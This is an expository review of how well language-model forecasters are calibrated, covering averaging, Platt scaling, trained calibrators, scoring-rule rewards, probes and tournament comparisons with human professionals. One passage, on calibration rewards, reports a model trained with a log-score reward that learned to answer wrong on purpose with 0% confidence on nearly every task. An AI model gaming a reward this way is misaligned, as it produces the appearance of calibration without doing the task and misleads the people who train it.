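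Peng and colleagues checked whether recalibration alone could explain their results by fitting a correction to each weaker model separately. The best corrected single model matched the strongest model in 7 of 16 groups but matched the best pair in only 2, which suggests that combining models adds something. But the comparison favors pairs, because the researchers picked the best pair and the best single model on the test questions, and a group of 18 models has up to 136 pairs of weaker models but only 17 weaker single models. The same selection inflates their main result, that some pair beat the strongest model in 11 of the 16 groups. The share of all pairs that beat the strongest model, 28%, is a safer figure.

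Adding more models to the average helped little. The fitted mean matched the strongest model in 11 groups with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five.

The sum of the fitted log-odds weights also indicates whether the average needs extremizing. It should be 2 for two forecasters with independent signals and 1 for two with the same signal. For the best pair in each of the 16 groups, the median sum is 1.01, and 14 of the sums lie between 0.76 and 1.10. So for most of these pairs, the plain log-odds average was already about as extreme as it should be. Perhaps the models in a pair shared most of their evidence, or they had different evidence but were each overconfident, as in the third row of the two-signal table. We can't tell which from the sums alone. The groups also share many models and questions, so these are far from 16 independent results.

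### How many bots to combine

Metaculus tested larger teams on live questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, described by Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, the platform ranked the bots on questions that the professionals did not answer and built teams from the top of that ranking. A team's forecast on a yes-no question was the median of its members' forecasts. The score on each question the professionals also answered was:

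100 × ln(team's probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

The best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of 2 to 10 bots scored about −2, with no clear difference between team sizes. A score of −2 means assigning about 2% less probability to what happened, such as 59% instead of 60%. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at around 50 bots. The official team of ten had a 95% confidence interval more than seven points wide, so even the improvement from one bot to two is uncertain.

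The largest teams also did worse in the summer tournament. According to Wilson, the top ten bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten, and all 274 bots together scored −12.08. A score of −12.08 means the bots gave what happened about 11% less probability than the professionals did, for example 53% instead of 60%.

These tests can't separate the effect of team size from that of bot quality, because every added bot ranks lower than those already in the team. A few bad forecasts have little effect on a median, but a majority of mediocre ones can make it less accurate. Many of the bots also share faults. About sixty of the 173 bots in the spring tournament were Metaculus' own and used the same prompt and mostly the same news service, so averaging their forecasts wouldn't remove an error caused by the prompt.

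### Repeated runs and different models

Repeated runs of one model differ only by chance and, if the model does its own research, by what each run finds. Averaging the runs reduces this variation but does not correct errors the model makes habitually. On the WorldAtlas question, for example, four of five runs overlooked the same decisive fact.

Different models can make different mistakes, so averaging their forecasts should reduce error. Schneider and Schramm's deliberation experiment compared groups of three different models with groups of three copies of one model. The comparison is fair because both kinds of group used the same three models. Even before any discussion, the median forecast of the mixed groups had a log loss 0.024 to 0.042 lower than the median forecast of the copies. Mixing models helped at least as much as the discussion that followed.

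Even different models are far from independent. Chu and Shen cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) to show that models' errors are correlated, which limits how much additional votes can add. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), cited by Peng and colleagues, found that the leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated, and that somewhat weaker but more different models can add a good deal.

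A correlation between forecasts is not always a fault, since two perfect forecasters would agree on everything. Averaging suffers only from correlated errors. Suppose a strong model's typical error is 10 points and a weaker model's is 12. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, their mean has an error variance of:

(10² + 12² + 2 × ρ × 10 × 12) / 4

The strong model alone has a variance of 100. If ρ is 0.9, the mean of the two forecasts has a variance of 115, so adding the weaker model makes the forecast worse. If ρ is 0.3, the variance falls to 79. Averaging helps only when the correlation is below 0.65. Nostreambot's developer could therefore sensibly include Grok for its low correlation with the other models, even if it were not among the best forecasters.

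Whether to extremize the average also depends on why the forecasts differ. Five runs that read the same articles resemble the two forecasters with one signal, and pushing their average towards 0% or 100% would probably make it overconfident. Models from several companies that search separately may need some extremizing, but if they are already overconfident, extremizing may be unnecessary. Wilson reports that the bot makers who answered Metaculus' spring survey gave conflicting advice about extremizing. They may all have been right about their own bots, since the bots may have differed in these ways.

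## Correcting the stated probability and training for calibration

Reasoning, searching, reviewing and averaging affect calibration only indirectly. A developer can act on it directly by correcting the stated probability with a formula or training the model to state better calibrated probabilities. If a simple formula removes most of the overconfidence, deliberation is worthwhile only if it has some other benefit, such as better discrimination.

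### Platt scaling

The best-known correction is Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999 for an older type of classifier. It multiplies the log odds of a forecast p by one number and adds another:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

The developer chooses the values of a and b that give the best log score on past forecasts with known outcomes. As in extremizing, a value of a above 1 makes forecasts more extreme, and a value below 1 makes them less extreme. The b term raises or lowers all the forecasts.

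Forecaster B's 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time, and its 10% forecasts come true 10% of the time. The log odds of 90%, 70% and 10% are 2.20, 0.85 and −2.20, so a and b have to satisfy:

a × 2.20 + b = 0.85

a × (−2.20) + b = −2.20

The solution is a = 0.69 and b = −0.67. With these values, the formula lowers 90% to 70% and leaves 10% unchanged. It would also lower 50% to 34%, but B never forecast 50%, so its record doesn't show whether 34% would be right.

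As long as a is positive, the correction doesn't change how the forecasts rank the questions, so the AUC, which depends only on that ranking, stays the same. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes an underconfident program that rated answers in a question-answering task. Platt scaling cut its ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and left its AUC unchanged.

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling without b. It can't move a forecast across 50%, which matters for a model that is nearly always certain but often wrong. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B had an ECE of 0.687 on one set of questions. Temperature scaling lowered it to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030.

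A third method, isotonic regression, fits a step function that never decreases as the forecasts increase. It can correct errors that Platt's smooth curve misses, but it gives all forecasts on the same step the same value. In the same tests, it merged an average of 20 distinct confidence levels into about 5, which loses some of the ranking.

Kevin Murphy adds a separate offset to b for each of ForecastBench's nine question sources, because the model was overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from the economic database DBnomics. An offset raises or lowers all the forecasts for one source, so it can correct forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. It can't make one source's forecasts less extreme and another's more extreme, because all sources share the same a. Offsets can also change the ranking of questions from different sources, so they may affect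 discrimination.

### A calibrator that reads the question

Platt scaling applies the same correction to every 70% forecast, whether it concerns an election or a share price. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to correct another model's forecast using both the question and the forecast. They call it the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator.

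The calibrator outputs a distribution over possible probabilities, built from beta distributions. A beta distribution has two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α / (α + β), and it narrows as α + β grows. Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 60%, but the second is much narrower. The mean of the output distribution is the corrected forecast, and its width indicates how uncertain that forecast is.

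The calibrator can't learn how wide the distribution should be from outcomes alone, because both of these distributions give the event the same 60% chance. So Dai and colleagues also trained it on human forecasts, using the spread of individual forecasts on Metaculus and the movement of prices over time on Polymarket. The training questions resolved before April 2025, and the 1,614 test questions resolved between August 2025 and January 2026.

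| Method | Claude Sonnet 4: Brier score | AUC | ECE | Qwen3-32B: Brier score | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected forecast | 0.146 | 0.723 | 0.104 | 0.158 | 0.661 | 0.111 |
| Mean of several runs | 0.143 | 0.736 | 0.100 | 0.143 | 0.700 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.723 | 0.034 | 0.142 | 0.661 | 0.079 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.724 | 0.038 | 0.137 | 0.662 | 0.040 |
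| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.125 | 0.742 | 0.027 | 0.133 | 0.686 | 0.046 |

The calibrator improved Claude's Brier score by 0.021, but Platt scaling, which fits only two numbers, improved it by 0.017. On this many questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of 0.02 to 0.03, so all three corrections left little measurable miscalibration in Claude's forecasts. The calibrator's main advantage is its higher AUC.

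Averaging had almost the opposite effect to Platt scaling. The mean of three Claude runs or ten Qwen runs had a higher AUC than a single run but was hardly better calibrated. For Qwen, averaging raised the AUC more than Platt scaling did. The two methods correct different faults, so a developer may gain from using both.

In another test, the calibrator was given only the question, without any forecast from Claude. This small model was much worse than Claude at predicting which events would happen (an AUC of 0.650), but its Brier score of 0.140 was better than Claude's uncorrected 0.146 because Claude's forecasts were poorly calibrated.

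Also giving the calibrator the forecasting model's reasoning made almost no difference. Reasoning helped more in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), where a small model reads several related forecasts and the reasoning behind them, then revises the forecasts together. A model that answers related questions separately may give inconsistent forecasts, such as a higher probability that a candidate wins by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%. The small model's revisions improved the Brier score of GPT-5.1 with search by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% when it saw only the questions and forecasts. The reasoning on one question may contain evidence that the forecasting model overlooked on another.

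### Why rewards for right answers can breed overconfidence

Many reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times and training makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Sarfati and colleagues point out that this reward does not distinguish a confident error from a cautious guess, so calibration can get worse while accuracy improves. If confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, training may also reinforce confident wording in general, since a confident mistake earns the same 0 as a hesitant one.

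Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a proper scoring rule to the reward. Their method is called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and its confidence c that the answer is right. With z as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = z − (c − z)²

A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.84 at 60%. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence is also p, and it then equals p². The model therefore does best by being right as often as possible and stating its true chance of being right.

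Replacing the squared error with the log score would sometimes reward the model for answering wrong on purpose. Suppose it has a 34% chance of solving a problem. If it tries and reports 34% confidence, it earns an average of 0.34 for accuracy and loses an average of 0.64 on the log score, for a total of −0.30. If it deliberately answers wrong and reports 0% confidence, it scores 0. By this calculation, a deliberately wrong answer scores better whenever the chance of a right answer is below about 65%.

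In a simple test by Damani and colleagues, a model trained with the log reward soon exploited the loophole by giving an invalid answer with 0% confidence on nearly every task. Its ECE and accuracy were both 0. The model trained with the squared error was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. The log score is safe to use as a reward for forecasts of yes-or-no events, because a model that states the probability of such an event can't choose an outcome that is sure to be wrong.

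RLCR can also improve calibration without improving discrimination. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The ECE fell, but the AUC did not rise. Before training, the model gave fewer than 5% of its answers a confidence below 50%, and reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model produces. Even after training, its confidence stayed concentrated on a few high values. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

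Their remedy is to train the model on a wide range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning starts. The target confidence for each attempt is halfway between the model's success rate on the problem and the result of that attempt, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, right attempts get a target of 80% and wrong ones get 30%, so the average target is still 60%. This stage improved both calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods they tested.

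### Five scoring rules as rewards

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B five times on the same 7,076 yes-no forecasting questions about news events, each time with a different proper scoring rule as the reward. The rules were the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score and two "beta" scores. One beta score gives most weight to differences among low probabilities, and the other to differences near 50%.

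These are the results on 965 questions that they had held back from training:

| Reward | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUC | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
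| Beta, near 50% | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| No training | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

The Brier reward gave the best Brier score, and the log reward gave the best log score and the best ECE. The difference in Brier score is too small to matter. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with each reward, the log reward gave the slightly better Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662). It also kept its advantage in ECE, averaging 0.043 against 0.066, although one of the three log runs had an ECE of 0.063.

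Longer responses did not go with better calibration, and the longest were about seven times as long as the shortest. Of the five trained models, the one with the longest responses had the worst ECE, and the rank correlation between length and ECE was 0.7. With only five models this could be chance, and the models were also trained with different rewards. A reward that gives most weight to forecasts near 50% does little to train a model to distinguish 5% from 15%, which could explain the high ECE without any effect of length. But better calibration doesn't require longer reasoning, because the log-trained model was better calibrated than the untrained model and its responses were about 30% shorter.

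Turtel and colleagues also took the median of five answers from each model, so averaging can be compared directly with training. For the untrained model, the median improved the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179 but barely changed the ECE (0.110 to 0.107). Training with the log reward cut the ECE of single answers to 0.043. Taking the median of five answers from the trained model improved its Brier score slightly, to 0.163, but did not improve its ECE.

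Much of the benefit of training may come from lowering the average forecast. Using a statistical model of forecasting errors, Turtel and colleagues attribute about 60% of the improvement from the log and Brier rewards to a smaller bias in the average forecast. The trained models gave low probabilities more often, and only 28.5% of the questions resolved yes. Platt scaling can also lower forecasts, but the researchers did not test it on the untrained model.

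Igoe and colleagues did make that comparison, on their biological hypotheses. After Platt scaling, the models without special training were almost as well calibrated as the trained ones. Only training improved discrimination. The best trained version had an AUC of 0.820, compared with 0.752 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.737 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the models that half of the hypotheses were true slightly improved calibration but worsened discrimination.

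### Reading confidence from inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and leaves the model unchanged. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an answer by Eternis-Forecaster 8B would be right, using roughly 50,000 questions with known outcomes.

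On the test questions, the best probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probability. They discriminated almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The stated probabilities were nearly right below 50% but too high above it. Answers with a stated probability of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those with about 75% were right 44% of the time.

The stated probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the probe did, which suggests that the error arises when the model turns its judgment into a number. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is mainly a failure of self-report rather than self-knowledge. But the probe was fitted to tens of thousands of outcomes, and the stated probabilities were not. Correcting them with a formula fitted to the same outcomes might have closed the gap in calibration. In a separate test on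 mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues did correct the stated confidence, using isotonic regression, and its ECE was slightly better than the probe's (0.125 against 0.143).

Platt scaling might not suit these forecasts, because the error is confined to those above 50%. The values of a and b that correct the 93% and 75% forecasts would also lower a 30% forecast, which was about right, to 16%. Isotonic regression could correct the high forecasts without changing the low ones.

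There is stronger evidence from another model, GLM-4.5-Air, that useful information gets lost before the model states its probability. The probe had an AUC of 0.783, and the stated probability had 0.691. The probe still did clearly better when the researchers left out responses that had already mentioned a probability in their reasoning. Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression could make the stated probabilities discriminate as well as the probe.

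Written reasoning is probably not the main source of the error in the Eternis models. Probes trained on activations from before any reasoning predicted which answers were right about as well as probes trained on later activations. In the forced-answer experiment, a larger Eternis model stated about the same confidence with and without reasoning.

### When the past is a poor guide

All these methods need past questions with known outcomes, and a small sample gives only a rough correction. If 30 of 100 questions resolved yes, the standard error of that share is 4.6 percentage points, so the right overall shift in the forecasts is uncertain by about as much. With a new model, a developer has to wait for outcomes or use older questions whose answers the model may have seen in training.

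The new questions also have to resemble the old ones. Dai and colleagues applied the corrections fitted to Metaculus and Polymarket questions to 3,208 questions from Kalshi:

| Forecaster | ECE, Metaculus and Polymarket | ECE, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, uncorrected | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| With Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 |
| With isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 |
| With the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.046 | 0.059 |
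| Trained with a log reward | 0.046 | 0.159 |

Both formulas made calibration worse on Kalshi, probably because base rates differ. A formula fitted to questions that mostly resolve no will lower the forecasts, which worsens calibration where yes is more common. The last row is a version of Qwen3-32B that Turtel and colleagues trained to forecast in an earlier project, so training can have the same problem. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator still helped, perhaps because it uses the question's text and can adjust its correction to the type of question.

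In Igoe and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, good calibration carried over to a field of biology missing from the training data, although discrimination did not. But exactly half the hypotheses in every field were true, so the base rate was the same across fields.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHAIN*, report even larger failures. They compared several corrections on eight forecasting datasets, four of which they treat as unfamiliar. The table gives the average ECE:

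| Model and datasets | Direct forecast | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, familiar | 0.197 | 0.256 | 0.183 | 0.168 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, familiar | 0.187 | 0.227 | 0.147 | 0.144 |
| DeepSeek-V3, familiar | 0.163 | 0.232 | 0.137 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini, unfamiliar | 0.177 | 0.338 | 0.118 | 0.156 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, unfamiliar | 0.143 | 0.303 | 0.093 | 0.165 |

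Platt scaling seems to have failed because it moved every forecast above 50%. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Gemini had exactly the same accuracy on each of the four unfamiliar datasets. On KalshiBench it was 39.8%, about what they would get by forecasting yes every time, since about 40% of Nel's KalshiBench questions resolved yes. This could have happened if the questions used for fitting had mostly resolved yes. Temperature scaling avoided the problem because it can't move forecasts across 50%, the same limitation that made it weak on Gemma 3 1B.

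### Correcting a forecast after deliberation

In the same table, a chain of thought reduced ECE on the familiar datasets about as much as temperature scaling of the direct forecasts did, but on the unfamiliar ones temperature scaling did better with both models. All the accuracy figures are multiples of 1/128, so each dataset seems to have had only 128 questions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could have an ECE of about 0.09 on so few questions, which makes the smaller differences unreliable. Liu and colleagues did not report temperature scaling of the forecasts made after a chain of thought, which would show how much miscalibration remained after the reasoning.

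Deliberation doesn't always remove the need for correction. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were badly calibrated on Igoe and colleagues' hypotheses even at high reasoning effort. The system in *AIA Forecaster* searches the news and combines several forecasts, but Platt scaling still improved its Brier score. The correction made forecasts more extreme because many were too close to 50%.

A developer without enough past outcomes might copy the numbers from another system, but this can make forecasts worse, because a single forecast that is already confident enough needs no extremizing. Yuan and colleagues fixed a at √3, or about 1.73, for the forecasts of GPT-5.1 with search, which turns a forecast of 80% into 92%. This correction made the Brier score 1.7% worse, whereas averaging ten runs improved it by 6.6%.

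Training can also leave little miscalibration for a formula to correct. When Dai and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the model trained with a log reward, its ECE on the Metaculus and Polymarket questions rose from 0.046 to 0.061. Isotonic regression lowered it slightly, from 0.046 to 0.037.

A developer therefore has to fit the correction to the last step's forecasts. Suppose the developer adds a review to forecaster B's procedure, and the review lowers its 90% forecasts to the correct 70%. If the old formula stays, it will lower them again, to 48%. The developer has to fit a new formula after changing any step that affects calibration, and that takes a new set of outcomes.

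## Complete forecasting systems and live tournaments

The effect of each step in a complete system depends on the other steps. Researchers can estimate a step's effect by removing it and scoring the system again, a test called an ablation. Live tournaments measure how well complete systems forecast, but provide much less information about why.

### Removing one step at a time

*AIA Forecaster* describes a system in which several agents each search repeatedly and reason about what they find. A supervising model reads their reasoning and produces one probability, which Platt scaling then adjusts.

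Murphy's agent, the one that keeps a written record of its evidence, works in up to ten steps, and a program averages five separate runs. Murphy tested it on 400 ForecastBench questions, half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and half from data series, and reports the results as a Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one that always answers 50% scores 50. The table shows Murphy's results converted back to Brier scores, with the two kinds of question weighted equally, beside the earlier results on search in the AIA system.

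| System | Part removed | Brier score with it | Brier score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AIA Forecaster* | All search | 0.114 | 0.123 |
| *AIA Forecaster* | Repeated search (one-shot instead) | 0.114 | 0.117 |
| *AIA Forecaster*, market questions | Market price | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Murphy, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Written record | 0.084 | 0.097 |
| Murphy, Gemini 3 Flash | Written record | 0.089 | 0.096 |
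| Murphy, GPT-5.4 | Written record | 0.094 | 0.092 |

None of these comparisons separates calibration from discrimination. The record's benefit to the two Gemini models came almost entirely from market questions.

Murphy also tested the record with Kimi K2.5 but left out the results because the model rarely finished without it. On market questions, the model submitted a forecast in 82.4% of runs with the record and only 6.2% without it, and the program counted each missing forecast as 50%. The results would have made the record look very valuable for forecasting, when its main effect was to save a usable forecast in case a run failed.

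Keeping more material did not help the agent either. In a separate test on 100 questions, it scored 75.1 on the Brier Index when it kept only the latest record and the newest search results, and 72.7 when it kept its whole history. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 4.4, so this could be chance, but the test gives no evidence that the agent needs its old search results once it has summarized them.

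*AIA Forecaster* calls Platt scaling, one of the last steps, essential for the best performance, while Murphy found no clear gain from it with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In earlier tests with Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling raised the Brier Index by 0.7 points when the model saw the market price and by 1.5 when it did not. A forecast that starts from a well-calibrated price has less miscalibration left to correct, which may explain part of the disagreement. The gains for Kimi may be overstated, because the data used to fit the scaling formula could include the same question on another date.

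They also disagree about the supervising model. In preliminary tests, Murphy gave a final model the reasoning from every run, without the probabilities, and let it search again. This did worse than a plain average of the runs' probabilities, possibly because the supervisor makes a new forecast with its own random error, whereas averaging reduces the error in the existing forecasts.

Murphy also tested a version of the averaging formula that could pull forecasts towards 50% when the runs disagreed. The best setting used no pull, which means the runs' average log odds were not overconfident enough for this adjustment to help. The formula could not move forecasts away from 50%, so the test doesn't show whether doing so (extremizing) would have improved them.

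### When one step depends on another

An ablation can mislead when it removes a step but keeps a correction that was fitted to that step. For example, the two forecasters in the section on averaging each see an independent signal that is right 80% of the time, and the best extremizing formula for their average has a = 2.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of two forecasters, extremized | 0.118 |
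| Average of two forecasters | 0.131 |
| One forecaster | 0.160 |
| One forecaster, extremized | 0.180 |

Removing one forecaster but keeping the recalibration formula overstates the benefit of averaging. The score worsens by 0.062 with the formula but by only 0.042 without it, and a single forecaster doesn't need the formula. The search comparisons in *AIA Forecaster* avoid this problem because they use scores from before any recalibration.

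Extremizing and Platt scaling overlap in a similar way. *AIA Forecaster* shows that Platt scaling is mathematically equivalent to a certain class of extremizing methods. The formula that pushes forecasts away from a shared starting point s illustrates this. Rearranged, it is:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + (1 − a) × ln(s / (1 − s))

The last term is a constant, so this is Platt scaling with that constant as its b. The correction for forecaster B had a = 0.69 and b = −0.67, which gives a starting point of 10%, so it pulled B's forecasts about a third of the way towards 10% in log odds. Extremizing an average before fitting Platt scaling adds nothing, because Platt scaling alone can produce any combination of the two.

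### A baseline without a language model

Murphy compared the complete agent with a baseline forecaster that uses no language model. The baseline copies the market price on market questions, and on data questions it uses the share of similar past questions that resolved yes as its forecast.

| Forecaster | Brier Index, market | Brier Index, data | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy's agent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 83.8 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
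| Cassi AI's system | 82.0 | 59.6 | 70.8 |
| Price and past frequencies | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |

The agent beat the baseline significantly overall and on data questions, but not on market questions. Cassi AI's system did not beat it significantly overall.

Deliberation does not account for all of the agent's advantage. A fifth of the data questions asked whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature on a later date. For these, the agent counts how often the temperature exceeded the threshold at the same time of year in the past, without using the language model. This formula has a Brier Index of 59.1, measured slightly differently, while Cassi AI's system scored 51.0, barely better than always answering 50%. On share prices, the agent scored 49.6. Reading can't reveal whether a share price will be higher in a month, so the agent can do no better than forecast close to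 50% on those questions.

Scores depend far more on the questions than on the system. Across 12 versions of the agent, differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, while differences between versions accounted for 2.7%. This is another reason to use paired comparisons.

### The Metaculus bot team against the professionals

Metaculus compares its team of leading bots with the professionals using the same scoring method it used for teams of different sizes. A margin of −20 therefore means the bots gave about 18% less probability than the professionals to what happened. The figures up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus, and the summer margin comes from Wilson.

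| Season | Bot team's margin per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6 (estimated) |

The summer interval is estimated from the published p-value of 0.935. Metaculus also ran a bot tournament in fall 2025, but its series has no comparison with professionals for that season.

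For the first year, the bots showed no clear improvement. In Metaculus' Q2 2025 analysis, the professionals' lead was statistically significant (p = 0.00001). By the following spring, it had nearly disappeared. The bots were using newer models by then, and many had more elaborate procedures, so it isn't possible to tell from the series which change narrowed the gap.

It also can't show directly whether calibration improved, but the spread of the scores gives some indication. Judging by the confidence intervals, the margin on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 42 points in Q2 2025 and 18 in spring 2026. Metaculus also notes that the bots had a small excess of heavy losses in earlier seasons, which had almost disappeared by spring. Fewer confident mistakes would produce this pattern, but so would bots agreeing with the professionals more often. The wider interval for the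 summer suggests that larger disagreements returned.

In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. This would happen if the professionals' forecasts were usually more extreme. For example, if the professionals say 95% and the bots say 90%, the bots lose 5 points if the event happens and gain 69 if it does not. The two teams would tie if such events happened about 93% of the time, which would make the professionals slightly overconfident and the bots slightly underconfident. Metaculus' scores alone can't confirm this explanation, because a few surprises on which the bots had better information could produce the same result.

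A calibration curve would test this directly, but Metaculus' spring analysis reports only scores, and a curve from one season would be noisy. The two teams answered 63 of the same yes-no questions. With those forecasts sorted into ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated team would have an expected calibration error of about 0.13. Combining several seasons would reduce the noise but would mix old models with new ones.

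### Forecasts of quantities

In spring, the bot team did best on numerical questions. It beat the professionals by 3.5 points on 21 continuous questions, but trailed them by 2.5 points on yes-no questions and by 5.0 on nine multiple-choice questions. In Q2 2025, it had trailed by 23 points on numerical questions. Metaculus warns against relying on such small samples.

The way Metaculus combines numerical forecasts may help. Instead of taking a median, it averages the forecasters' whole probability distributions. The result has this variance:

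variance of the combined forecast = average variance of the forecasts + variance of their means

If two bots forecast Tesla's deliveries, one around 340,000 cars and the other around 400,000, each with a standard deviation of 20,000, the combined forecast has a standard deviation of about 36,000. Disagreement between the bots widens the forecast, which reduces overconfidence when their intervals are too narrow, but the forecast stays too narrow if all the bots are wrong in the same way.

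Metaculus applies the same method to the professionals, so it doesn't automatically favor the bots. It helps the bots more only if their separate forecasts are too narrow and disagree more than the professionals' do. The bots also avoid the penalty for their very worst answers, because Metaculus rejects forecasts that put almost no probability inside a question's permitted range.

### Individual bots and individual professionals

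Individual bots trailed the professionals by more than the team results suggest. In spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot. In summer, according to Wilson, four professionals outscored every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places.

The tournament's conditions may explain why the bots caught up sooner as a team. The professionals had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. Each professional's final forecast could therefore already include what the others knew, leaving less to gain from averaging. The bots had an hour and a half. If they worked separately, taking their median would remove more random error than taking the professionals' median. The tournament didn't test this explanation, and the bots also differed from the professionals in many other ways.

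The Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public, gives a broader comparison with people. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 one of its own plain bots, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, many of whom answered only a few questions. Against the 54 who forecast more than three quarters of the questions, the bot also ranked 33rd, which is below the middle.

More elaborate bots did better. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a system from the company Preseen came third in the same competition. On August 20, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, and one called laertes was first. De Neufville, who had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, now thinks they are close. De Neufville has worked with Preseen and so has an interest in the result.

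### ForecastBench and the market price

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. It tested whether the four leading submissions, from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, differed in accuracy from the superforecasters, and found no statistically significant difference (one-sided p-values from 0.14 to 0.41). This is weaker evidence of parity than showing that any difference is small.

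The superforecasters' results date from July 2024, and the systems answered later questions. The comparison therefore depends on how well the institute adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's, then adds back a reference average m. With d as the difference between the two Brier scores:

adjusted Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(d + m))

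This index can change without any new forecasts. *The copier line*, a 2026 critique of the benchmark's market scores, reports that the superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the reference average rose by 36.9%, while their d stayed at −0.0173. The formula gives the same drop. The superforecasters' market score of 80.3 in April 2026 implies m = 0.056, and raising m by 36.9% to 0.077 lowers the index to 75.6. A drop in published scores between months can therefore occur without a decline in skill.

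The market price raises a more basic difficulty. The April leaderboard, which Murphy reproduces, includes models that received the price and gave one answer without any search or tools:

| Forecaster | Market | Data | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 80.3 | 63.9 | 70.9 |
| Cassi AI's ensemble | 75.8 | 61.5 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, one answer | 75.6 | 61.5 | 67.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 75.2 | 61.8 | 67.8 |
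| GPT-5, one answer | 74.5 | 61.3 | 67.2 |
| Foresight-32B | 74.9 | 61.1 | 67.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro, answering once, scored as well as Cassi AI's much more elaborate system. They answered different sets of questions, so small differences mean little, but the table does not support the idea that these scores required a long procedure. As with GPT-4.5, much of the single-answer models' calibration may come from the market price.

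*The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than they would have by copying the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat that price.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, raises the copying problem too. It also objects that sports or climate databases can settle some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. The company's clients ask instead about new risks and situations with little data. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but calibration on sports results still doesn't guarantee calibration on a new geopolitical crisis.

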